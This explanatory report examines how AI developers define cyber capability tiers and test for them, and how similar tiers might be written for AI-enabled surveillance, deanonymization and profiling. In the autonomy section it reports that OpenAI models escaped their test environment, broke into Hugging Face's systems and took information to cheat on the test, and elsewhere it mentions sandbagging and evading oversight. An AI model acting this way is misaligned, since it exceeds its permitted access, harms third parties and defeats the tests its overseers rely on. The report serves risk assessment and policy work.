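# From Attack Benchmarks to Risk Thresholds: Cyber Capability Tiers and Their Lessons for AI Surveillance

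## What cyber tiers and privacy attacks are

A cyber capability tier is a level of hacking ability that an AI developer describes in advance, along with the safeguards it will apply to any model that reaches it. OpenAI has two such tiers, High and Critical, and first placed a model in the Critical tier on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*. It judged that the model, Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Developers make such judgements largely by giving a model hacking exercises, scoring its attempts, and deciding whether the results match the tier's description.

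Someone could also misuse a model to invade people's privacy. A model may be able to work out who wrote an anonymous post, or which city its author lives in, and researchers can score those abilities much as they score hacking. It is harder to say whether they can also turn the scores into tiers, and the answer depends on how that conversion works for hacking.

### Tests, thresholds and tiers

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a hacking exercise in which the player retrieves a hidden string of text, the flag, from a vulnerable system. For example, a practice website might store private notes, with the player's own note at a web address ending in 42. The player logs in and changes the 42 to a 1. The administrator's note appears, with the flag in it, because the site doesn't check whether the player is allowed to see it. The player submits the flag to solve the task.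 Changing the number is a small exploit, meaning a working way to abuse a software flaw. The organisers planted this flaw, whereas a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a common scoring method, which lets people compare models. Some cyber benchmarks are quizzes about security. Others give the model practical tasks, which it works through as an agent by running commands on a computer and reading the output. A cyber range is an emulated computer network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack, such as breaking into one machine, gaining higher privileges there and using them to reach the next.

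None of these tests specifies what score counts as dangerous. Developers separately set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards once reached. When a developer sets several ranked levels, each one is a tier. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model in its High tier, and also during development for a model in its Critical tier.

Developers could have based their thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, or on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares these options with capability thresholds. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Risk is what everyone cares about, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely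 related to harm than computing power, and it has become the most common choice for cyber. However, every capability threshold is a stand-in for a risk that the developer has not measured directly.

### Uplift and autonomous operation

Most cyber thresholds are variations on two ideas, according to the Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

One is uplift, which is how much better, faster or more cheaply someone can do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. If a model explains a famous attack to a person who could have found the same explanation with a search engine, the uplift is close to zero, however fluent the explanation. Developers worry most about novice uplift, the gain for people without training, because there are far more of them than skilled hackers. How much uplift is too much is a matter of judgement.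 The thresholds use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and the Forum concedes that the industry has no agreed meaning for them.

The other idea is autonomous operation, in which a model carries out a whole attack from a general goal, without a person directing the steps. Unlike a human attacker, who gets tired and can handle only so many targets, an autonomous system can attack many at once, day and night. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an unplanned example from July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. People had set the original task, but nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

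Uplift and autonomy also apply outside hacking. A model may provide uplift to a person trying to unmask an anonymous critic, and a model that works through a million accounts overnight is operating autonomously.

### Privacy attacks and surveillance

A privacy attack is the use of a model to learn something about a person from data, and it can take three forms.

Attribute inference means deducing a fact about someone that they never stated. For example, if someone complains online about a late tram, mentions a local holiday and describes the view from a bridge, a model can infer which city they live in.

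Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person, or to another account. A model might link an anonymous reviewer of hiking boots to a named engineer on a professional network because the two share a home region, an unusual hobby and a habit of misspelling the same word.

Profiling means assembling scattered facts into a description of one person. A model could use a few years of public reviews, photographs and event listings to write a page on somebody's daily routine, friends and political opinions.

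In all three cases, the model works on other people's data, which the user supplies or the model finds. Models leaking their training data is a separate problem.

The Forum includes reconnaissance among the skills that cyber evaluations cover, and some of those evaluations already test whether a model can gather public information about a target. But the target is typically a system, network or organisation, and the information is used to prepare a break-in. In a privacy attack, the goal is to obtain the information itself.

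Surveillance is broader than a privacy attack. It is the continuing collection and analysis of information about people in order to watch, sort or act on them. A man who uses a model to find out which of his neighbours writes an anonymous blog has carried out one privacy attack, which ends when he has the name. A government office conducts surveillance if it runs every public account in a city through a model each week and keeps a list of the people who wrote about a strike. The office may use deanonymization, but it doesn't need to, since many people post under their own names. Its power comes from covering everybody and repeating the analysis every week.

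### From a score to a harm

Assigning a tier from a test score takes four inferences, which assessors usually leave unstated: the score shows that the model has a skill, the skill supports a real operation, the operation helps a given actor do something that was previously out of reach, too slow or too expensive, and that help causes harm. Each inference can fail, and the uncertainty compounds. An assessor who is 80% sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41% sure of the whole chain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

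A benchmark score can misstate a model's skill. A model may solve a public CTF because someone posted the solution online and it ended up in the training data, so the score overstates what the model can do. Scores can also be too low, because testers gave the model poor tools or because the model underperformed on purpose, a behaviour called sandbagging that is on OpenAI's list of research topics. Deanonymization tests built on famous people have a problem similar to leaked CTF solutions, since a model could score well by remembering those people.

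A model with a real skill may still be unable to carry out a full operation. The Forum notes that CTF testers tell the model exactly what to go after, while an actual intruder faces a much vaguer situation. Cyber ranges are more realistic but may have no defenders. The clearest example of this gap comes from biology. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a trial with 153 participants in a physical laboratory found no significant effect on completing the work, at least with models from mid-2025. Deanonymization has a similar gap, because picking the right account out of a hundred candidates is much easier than finding one person on the open internet, who may have no second account to find.

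Whether an operation helps depends on who is doing it. CSIS describes a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise, staff or legal authority, and the model adds others. The added rungs matter if they let the actor reach an outcome that was too high before. A model that guesses a user's name adds little for a police force that can order the platform to hand it over, but a great deal for a stalker with no such authority. The Forum observes that current cyber thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups. That is defensible for hacking, since experts may get less immediate value from the tools, but it would be a serious omission in a threshold for surveillance. Governments and large companies are among the most likely users of AI surveillance, and large organisations may gain the most from cheap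 analysis because they already hold the data.

Finally, helping an attacker does not always lead to harm, because defenders have the models too. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. A software maker can also patch a flaw once it knows about it. The subject of a privacy attack has fewer remedies, because ten years of old posts can't be patched. However, whoever learns the name behind an account may never use it, so the harm can range from none to physical assault. The Forum also leaves open how developers should weigh a little uplift for many attackers against a lot of uplift for one. Surveillance raises the same difficulty in counting harm to victims, because small intrusions can be spread over a whole population.

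### Which domains developers track now

Developers publish their thresholds in safety policies, often called frontier AI frameworks. The main ones are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). None of the thresholds below concerns surveillance or privacy.

| Developer | Version | Domains with thresholds |
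|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2, April 15, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, at two levels; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |

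OpenAI's version is the oldest of the three and may not last much longer. In August 2026, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the policy to better reflect future models' capabilities and the settings in which they will run. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety assessment of that model generation, still used the same three categories on November 17. OpenAI has a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It doesn't cover surveillance either.

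The Anthropic thresholds in the table do not include cyber, although an earlier version of that policy covered it. The wider field also appears to omit surveillance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the research nonprofit METR, lists the threats covered by twelve developers' policies as of December 2025, and surveillance is not among them. The closest entries are Nvidia's and Cohere's, which mention unlawful discrimination.

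A developer may still have rules on a subject for which it has no tier. Anthropic, for example, says that its usage policy deals with concerns outside the catastrophic risks in its scaling policy. But a usage policy governs what customers may do, and does not set a level of ability at which the company must test for a danger and strengthen its protections.

OpenAI's published criteria for adding a domain partly explain the gap. The risk must be plausible and measurable. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same outcome at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. And the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Surveillance fits several of these criteria poorly. Governments were watching their populations long before 2021,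 so any novelty would have to come from scale and cost. The damage usually builds up slowly, and much of it, such as people keeping quiet because they think someone is watching, never shows up as a death or a financial loss.

A harm can develop slowly and still be given a capability level, though. Google has set an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, while acknowledging that the harm would unfold more slowly and that its own research is at an early stage. In April 2026 Google also added a lower kind of threshold for significant harms that fall short of severe, and said it might extend these thresholds to further risks. A surveillance tier would fit more easily there than under OpenAI's criteria, if someone could specify what a model must be able to do to reach it.

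## Stating what a tier means before testing

Before anyone can test for a tier, someone has to write down what a model at that tier lets people do. A score of 60% on a set of hacking exercises means little until the tester knows which ability the exercises should detect. Writing the definition first also makes it harder for a developer to change the threshold after an unwelcome result.

Developers usually work backwards from a harm. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to start from the worst outcomes and find the step at which attackers usually get stuck. Suppose a criminal group already has ransomware and stolen passwords, but nobody who can move through a company's network unnoticed. A model that writes better ransomware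 would add little for this group. The tier should describe the ability to move through networks, because a model with that ability would remove the group's obstacle.

### How OpenAI's tiers changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels for cybersecurity. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the lower two, which it said its procedures had not used, and reworded the other two. In both versions, a hardened target is a system its owner has strengthened against attack, for example by installing every update and requiring a second login step.

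| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation | Dropped |
| Medium | Makes operators much more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Dropped |
| High | Without human help, develops proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws |
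| Critical | Without human help, finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in all software projects, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | The same, except that "all software projects" became many hardened, real-world critical systems |

The change to High moved the emphasis from rare attacks to numerous ones. In 2023, OpenAI's example of a high-value exploit was one that takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. OpenAI reasoned that a shortage of weaker flaws was not holding attackers back, because those were already cheap to buy. Under the 2025 wording, a model that found and exploited ordinary but useful flaws in bulk could reach High without producing an exploit of that quality. The word "including" also leaves the list open, so a model might reach High by removing a bottleneck in a way OpenAI did not name.

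Critical became easier to test when "many" replaced "all." Read literally, "all software projects" meant that failing on a single program would keep a model from meeting the condition, and nobody could check every program. "Many" is easier to satisfy, though OpenAI gives no number. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. But *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still used the 2025 wording when it reported that OpenAI could not rule out that level for Astra.

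The meaning of a tier also changed. In 2023, OpenAI gave each model one risk score before safeguards and another after them, and could release the model only if the second score was Medium or lower. Good safeguards could therefore lower a model's tier. Since 2025, the tier has described only the model's ability, and OpenAI has separately assessed whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI now says its earlier practice of rerunning ability tests on the safeguarded model was flawed.

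Even a published definition can change when a company paraphrases it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model as one that can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first condition is stricter than the framework's, which doesn't require zero-days. The second is looser, because a model can assist an intruder without automating anything.

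### Google's level and Anthropic's gap

Google has a single cyber level, which a model reaches when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google defines "additional" in a footnote as relative to a world without generative AI. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't specify the kind of system under attack or how much the model does by itself.

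The lower thresholds that Google added in April 2026, called tracked capability levels, don't yet include cyber. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade basic oversight and to use details of the setting in which it is running. A developer can easily write a lower tier in this style. The weapons version has the same actors and the same kind of help as the critical level above it, but the harm is "significant" instead of "severe". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from a team member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier warning but objects that Google never explains where "significant" harm becomes "severe".

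Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its cyber category before defining a threshold for it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of the wording. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, described an ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but added that the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. Anthropic was only monitoring cyber capabilities at that point, yet the Forum included the description in a table of its members' thresholds. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed the category, and Anthropic had not restored it in version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026.

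Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills, as Anterola and colleagues note, but under this policy no result commits it to stronger safeguards. It also covers cyber offense in its separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which it published to meet a California law.

### The five slots of a definition

Each of these definitions specifies some of the same five elements: who uses the model, what they attack, how much the model does alone, the scale of the operation or harm, and the baseline for comparison. The table adds two more tiers from the Forum's collection.

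| Tier | Actor | Target | Automation | Scale | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Not stated | Reasonably hardened systems, or useful flaws | Whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | Enough to remove limits on scaling | Not stated |
| OpenAI Critical | Not stated | Hardened systems | Complete | Many critical systems | Not stated |
| Google cyber level | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Severe harm | World without generative AI |
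| Amazon | Moderately skilled, such as someone with undergraduate knowledge | New, high-value flaws | Developing and using exploits | Not stated | Publicly available research and tools |
| Meta Cyber 1 | Not stated | Fully updated company network with multi-factor login | Complete | One corporate-scale network | Not stated |

If a tier's definition leaves something unspecified, assessors have to fill it in themselves, and two assessors may do so differently. The baseline is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose a developer compares each new model only with the previous one, and each makes attackers 30% faster. No single increase looks dramatic, but after five releases attackers work about 3.7 times as fast (1.3⁵). Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline makes the cumulative increase visible.

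Developers have specified their tiers more fully for biology. OpenAI's High tier for biology concerns a novice with a basic relevant technical background, compared with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model would let the team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, if the best AI models available were those of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Assessors could still disagree about whether a model meets this description, but they would have much less to guess.

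### Abilities and outcomes

Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's tiers as capability-based, because they depend on what the model can do, and Google's level as outcome-based, because it depends on the harm that would follow. The Forum, however, classifies Google's level as capability-based, and the level's wording does include both a capability (the uplift a model provides) and an outcome (the expected harm). Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High and Google's level describe roughly the same danger, yet a model could reach High without reaching Google's level.

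For example, suppose testers confirm that a model can break into the networks of medium-sized companies without help. The model then meets OpenAI's High definition. To apply Google's definition, the testers would also have to estimate how many criminals would use the model, how quickly defenders would respond, and how much the criminals would have stolen anyway. If they estimate one extra incident costing $5 billion, whether that is "severe" depends on which definition of severity they use. It is above the billion-dollar line for catastrophic risk in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the model would be High at OpenAI but below Google's threshold.

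Neither style is enough alone for surveillance. An outcome-based tier would almost never apply if "severe" means mass death or enormous financial loss, and a tier based on an ability such as "can infer a person's city from their posts" would cover harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. Google's harmful manipulation level combines the two styles by naming an ability, the kind of setting in which it matters, and a severe harm that could reasonably follow. A surveillance tier could copy this structure.

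OpenAI's 2023 framework also offers a precedent for grading a capability that involves no exploits. It had four levels for persuasion, defined by comparison with familiar human efforts. At Low, the model's writing was about as persuasive as a poor-quality article, and at Medium it matched a typical opinion piece. A High model was as effective as a person who changes opinion across a whole country, and a Critical one could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and now handles them through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

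### Novices, experts and autonomy

Novice uplift, expert uplift and autonomous operation are separate capabilities, and a model can be strong in one and weak in another. OpenAI's 2023 levels put speeding up professionals at Medium and attacking without human help at High and Critical, an order that makes it look as if models first help skilled people and later replace them.

One model might guide a beginner through a known attack, correcting each mistake. It provides novice uplift, but it would teach an expert nothing and can't act alone. Another might halve the time a specialist needs to find a zero-day, if the specialist chooses where to look and discards its bad ideas. It would be nearly useless to a beginner. A third might scan the internet unattended and break into every machine it finds with an old, well-known flaw. It is highly autonomous, but offers an expert no new technique.

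The three overlap somewhat, since a model that needs only a goal can also help a beginner who can state one, but this doesn't rank them. A model reaches Microsoft's Critical level if it either gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in exploiting major flaws or enables a well-resourced expert to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. That wording avoids a false ranking, but readers can't tell from the label "Critical" which danger the developer found.

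### The same slots for surveillance

No developer has published a surveillance tier, so the entries below are illustrations with the same components as cyber definitions. They describe three actors with very different resources.

| Slot | Stalker | Company | State agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person with no investigative training and only public data | A firm with analysts and records on its staff or customers | Trained analysts with a large budget and legal power to demand data |
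| Target | One particular person, who may be hiding | Everyone in a workforce or customer base | A population, or everyone in it who fits a description |
| Automation | Gets from a few known facts to an account or address without the user choosing the steps | Updates profiles without an analyst reading the records | Collects, analyses and ranks, so that officials see only the final list |
| Scale | One victim per user, but possibly many users | Thousands to millions of people | Millions of people, analysed again every week |
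| Baseline | Search engines, people-search websites and an evening's work | The firm's existing analysts and software | The agency's existing staff, software and legal powers |

A tier for stalking might be defined as the point at which a model lets an untrained person find, in one evening, the new address of someone who has moved away and changed their accounts, when previously they would have had to hire an investigator. A tier for workplace surveillance might be the point at which a model lets an employer infer from internal messages which of 50,000 workers are likely to join a union, and keep the list current without hiring more analysts.

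The agency's definition depends on volume. Suppose it has 500 analysts, each of whom can review 20 people a day. Together they review 10,000 people a day, so a city of 5 million takes them 500 days. To review the whole city every week, the agency would need almost 36,000 analysts. A tier could describe a model that lets the existing 500 analysts review the whole city every week.

Ranking these definitions by the power of the actor, with the stalker at the bottom and the state at the top, would repeat the mistake of the single ladder. The stalker needs the model to solve one hard case, perhaps with very little information. The agency needs adequate judgements about millions of easy cases, at a low cost per case. A small, cheap model that sorts signed posts by political opinion could meet the agency's definition and fail the stalker's, while a slow, expensive model that is very good at finding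 one hidden person could do the reverse.

The baseline also has to change with the actor. Amazon's comparison with publicly available research and tools would suit the stalker, who has nothing else. For an agency, the same comparison would overstate what the model adds, because it would include things the agency could already do with its own databases and legal powers.

### Words that don't carry over

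Hacking terms fit surveillance worst when a tier definition describes the target. "Hardened target" has a rough equivalent only for the stalker's victim, who might use a different name on every site, post no photographs and ask people-search websites to remove their address. A definition could list those precautions, much as Meta lists software updates and multi-factor login. Quick agreement on the list is unlikely, since the Forum reports little consensus on best practice even in computer security.

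Most people in the company's or the agency's records have taken no precautions, and a worker can't withdraw messages that the employer already holds. The difficulty for the company or the agency comes from the data. A tier's definition could specify how scattered or indirect the evidence is, for example by requiring the model to identify likely union members from messages that never mention a union.

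"Zero-day" has no good equivalent in surveillance. The closest is an inference that nobody expected the data to support, such as detecting an illness from a change in when someone posts. Unlike a zero-day, it would keep working on old posts after people learned of it. For the stalker and the company, a definition could replace "zero-day" with inferring a fact that the person never stated and the user could not have looked up. For the agency, which can do harm with posts people made under their own names, the definition could drop novelty and specify what share of the population the model covers, and how often.

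OpenAI's term "critical systems" translates more easily to surveillance, where the counterpart is people for whom exposure is especially dangerous, such as a journalist's confidential source or someone who has fled a violent partner. "Functional" is harder to translate. A working exploit gives the attacker access, so the attacker can see that it worked. But a model can confidently name the wrong person, and the user may have no way to tell, so a surveillance definition would also have to state how often the model must be right.

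## Choosing tasks that represent a real operation

OpenAI's High tier includes models that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target. Testers can't check whether a model fits that description by having it attack a real company, so they need smaller substitute tasks that are safe to run and easy to score but require the same skills as the real attack.

### OpenAI's three skills

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety assessment of a coding model, shows how the company chose its tasks. OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm by either route in its High definition (automating whole operations, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws). It concluded that all of them had required the same three skills, and it assigned a benchmark to each skill.

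| Skill | Benchmark | Limits that OpenAI states |
|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits that work in real operations | Professional-level CTF tasks | The attack path is scripted and the skills are isolated. The model doesn't have to plan a campaign, deceive anyone or adapt to an opponent. |
| Automating a whole attack from a goal | Cyber range | The network has no defences or monitoring that could disrupt the model. It also has less clutter than a real one, so the best path is easier to find. |
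| Consistency, which lets an attacker do more damage or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in real web applications | It covers only web applications, whose flaws are less widely useful to attackers than flaws in operating systems. |

CVE-Bench is the least obvious choice because OpenAI's security experts consider the vulnerabilities in it fairly straightforward, so a high score doesn't show that a model has advanced skills. OpenAI uses the benchmark to measure how reliably a model succeeds at routine work. The model gets only a general description of the task, without the application's source code or any hint about the vulnerability. Reliability matters because an attacker who needs fifty tries for each target spends more and is easier to detect, since some monitoring systems look for repeated attempts.

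If every severe incident required all three skills, a model that lacks one of them could not have carried out any of those incidents alone. OpenAI therefore treats excellent results on all three benchmarks as necessary for High but, given the limits in the table, not as sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI concluded only that it could no longer rule High out.

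The argument holds for a model working alone, but it is weaker for uplift. A criminal group that already buys good exploits and has patient staff may lack only automation. A model that did badly on CTF tasks but well on the cyber range could supply it, even though the model failed one of the "necessary" tests.

Outsiders also can't check the list of skills, because OpenAI doesn't name the incidents behind it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models, its accounts of who might cause harm and how, and no third party validates them. If OpenAI had studied different incidents, it might have found a fourth skill.

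### Google DeepMind's attack stages

Google DeepMind began with the cost of each part of an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) used a seven-stage scheme that the defence company Lockheed Martin developed to describe intrusions. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file or exploit (weaponization), delivers it, uses it to break in, installs something that keeps access open, controls the machine remotely, and finally steals or destroys what they came for.

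The researchers needed to know which of these stages hold attackers back. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They also picked thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017, and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the days of labour and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage. The experts assumed that a Google specialist of median skill was doing the work without AI. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

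Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and averaged about 36% of the cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%. Installation averaged only 3%. In an attack with those proportions, a model that halved the cost of weaponization would cut the total by about 18%, while halving the cost of installation would cut it by less than 2%. A tester with limited time should therefore spend more of it on weaponization than on installation. These figures are rough because only one or two experts estimated the costs of each attack, and a Google specialist may find different things difficult than a criminal does.

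Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from the security firm Pattern Labs. The firm had not published them, so the model was unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. The model solved 11.

| Difficulty | What the challenges demand | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common flaw in a new setting | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining two exploits | 4 of 28 |
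| Hard | Several insights and difficult programming, a challenge even for experienced practitioners | 1 of 12 |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. That result is now dated, but the differences between skills are still instructive. The model succeeded on 40% of tasks that involved staying hidden and about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, noted that existing evaluations often overlooked hiding and keeping long-term access. Testing only exploitation would have missed what this model did best. OpenAI's three benchmarks partly share that gap, since they test whether a model can avoid discovery only indirectly, through how consistently it succeeds.

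OpenAI's method suits tiers for autonomous operation because it tests whether a model has everything an attack needs. Google DeepMind's suits tiers for uplift because it measures how much a model lowers the cost of an attack's expensive stages. With either method, evaluators still have to decide which attack they are testing for. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to describe it in a scenario that names the attacker, the tools and skills the attacker already has, the flaws, the techniques, the stages and the likely damage. They can then match each scenario to particular tests and revise it as attackers change their methods.

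For a criminal group that has ransomware but nobody who can move through a network unnoticed, evaluators would choose cyber range exercises that require this skill and could leave out tasks on writing malware.

### Five stages of surveillance

Surveillance can also be divided into stages. The table follows an imaginary government office that wants to know who is organising a strike in its city.

| Stage | What the office does | What limited it before language models |
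|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Gathers posts, photographs and membership lists | Mainly access to the data, and the programming needed for each new source |
| Linking | Decides that a forum account and a personnel record belong to the same worker | Labour, unless the records shared something like a phone number |
| Inferring | Works out from messages that the worker is angry about pay and that others listen to her | Labour, because somebody had to read the messages |
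| Selecting | Compares all the city's workers and picks out 200 | Labour for written text; software could already rank people by structured data such as call records |
| Acting | Questions, dismisses or threatens the 200 | Staff and legal authority |

Human labour was the main limit on surveillance that relied on ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) labelled the personal details in 520 Reddit profiles by hand, which took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes a profile. At that rate, labelling profiles for a city of 5 million people would take more than a million hours. The researchers estimated that a model did the work 240 times faster and 100 times more cheaply. At that speed, the city would take about 4,500 hours, which an office could spread over many copies of the model running at once.

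Nobody has estimated the cost of each stage of a surveillance operation as Google DeepMind did for cyberattacks. But the inferring stage would almost certainly pass the 10% mark in any operation that covered a whole city and relied on written text. The linking stage used to need similar effort. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used LLMs to match work that would take a dedicated investigator hours.

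*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) covers a narrower kind of operation, in which people study individuals on social media and then approach them. It lists 38 capabilities, arranged by the phases of intelligence work. Casoria and Romano object that the usual attack chain reduces the profiling of a target to one early step. In their scheme, profiling connects passive watching with active contact. The operations they cover end with a deceived employee or a stolen password, so the list would need additions to describe an office that watches a whole city.

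### Tests of inference

Researchers have tested how well models infer personal details far more than they have tested the stages that follow. Staab and colleagues asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status, from comments that Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016. GPT-4, the strongest, was right on its first guess 85% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and least accurate on income (about 63%). In one example, a person complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction, and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. With explicit mentions of places removed, it still got the location right 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

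These scores depend on the researchers' judgement about each user. The researchers could use a search engine, and they left out labels they weren't fairly sure of, but they never asked the users. If GPT-4 had correctly inferred something the researchers missed, it would have received no credit, so the scores can't show how far a model exceeds a careful human reader.

Every benchmark in this field needs a source of right answers. The organisers of a CTF know the flag because they planted it, but researchers studying real people have to get the facts of their lives from somewhere else and can't responsibly publish them. Staab and colleagues never released their Reddit profiles. *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a collection of transcribed speech, describes two alternatives. RedDust labels more than 300,000 Reddit users from what they openly say about themselves, while SynthPAI consists of over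 7,800 comments by invented people. Labels based on self-disclosure over-represent people who are open about their lives, and invented people may give clearer clues than real ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) similarly criticises earlier studies for relying on scraped or synthetic text and on labels that came from the writers themselves or from a model.

A high score can also reflect an easy question. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), the model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 details, and one of its three guesses was right for 94.3%. When the model guessed how often someone gets social or emotional support, its first guess was right only 39.6% of the time. Allowing three guesses raised this to 81.1%, mainly because the question has few possible answers.

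Most of these tests count an answer as simply right or wrong, although knowing someone's city is very different from knowing their building. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, built a benchmark called SopriBench that makes this distinction. It contains 50 invented social media users with 500 posts and 1,569 images. In 63% of the cases where the posts give away a private fact, the clues are spread over several posts. Each correct inference earns a detail score from 0 to 1, weighted by how sensitive the fact is on a scale of 1 to 5:

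exposure score = sum of (detail × sensitivity) ÷ sum of sensitivities

Suppose a model partly identifies someone's home address (detail 0.5, sensitivity 5) and names their hobby exactly (detail 1, sensitivity 1). Its exposure score is (2.5 + 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.58, although an ordinary accuracy measure would give it 100%. The researchers' best system, which forms guesses and checks them against other posts, scored 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the best alternative. Removing the checking step made more answers roughly right but lowered the exposure score.

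Those tests all give the model a fixed body of material and ask for one profile. *StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to real surveillance, which is continuous. It uses more than 120,000 public posts, collected over 30 days from 7,451 real users of five Chinese platforms. The model receives each user's posts in batches and rewrites its profile after every batch. It then has to pick, from a list of topic tags, the ones that the user will attach to the next batch. A quarter of the tags are correct, and the rest are decoys, such as trending topics and interests that the user has dropped. The users' later behaviour supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

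Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 14 models, finding 52% of the correct tags, compared with 24% for random choice and 34% for the best method without a language model. The models were much better at predicting that an interest would continue than at spotting a new one. Gemini 3 Flash found 70% of the continuing interests and 46% of the new ones. The models were also slow to notice when an interest had faded. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly chose 48% of the abandoned interests on its lists, and every other model chose more than half. An office with this weakness would keep people on its watch list long after they had left the movement.

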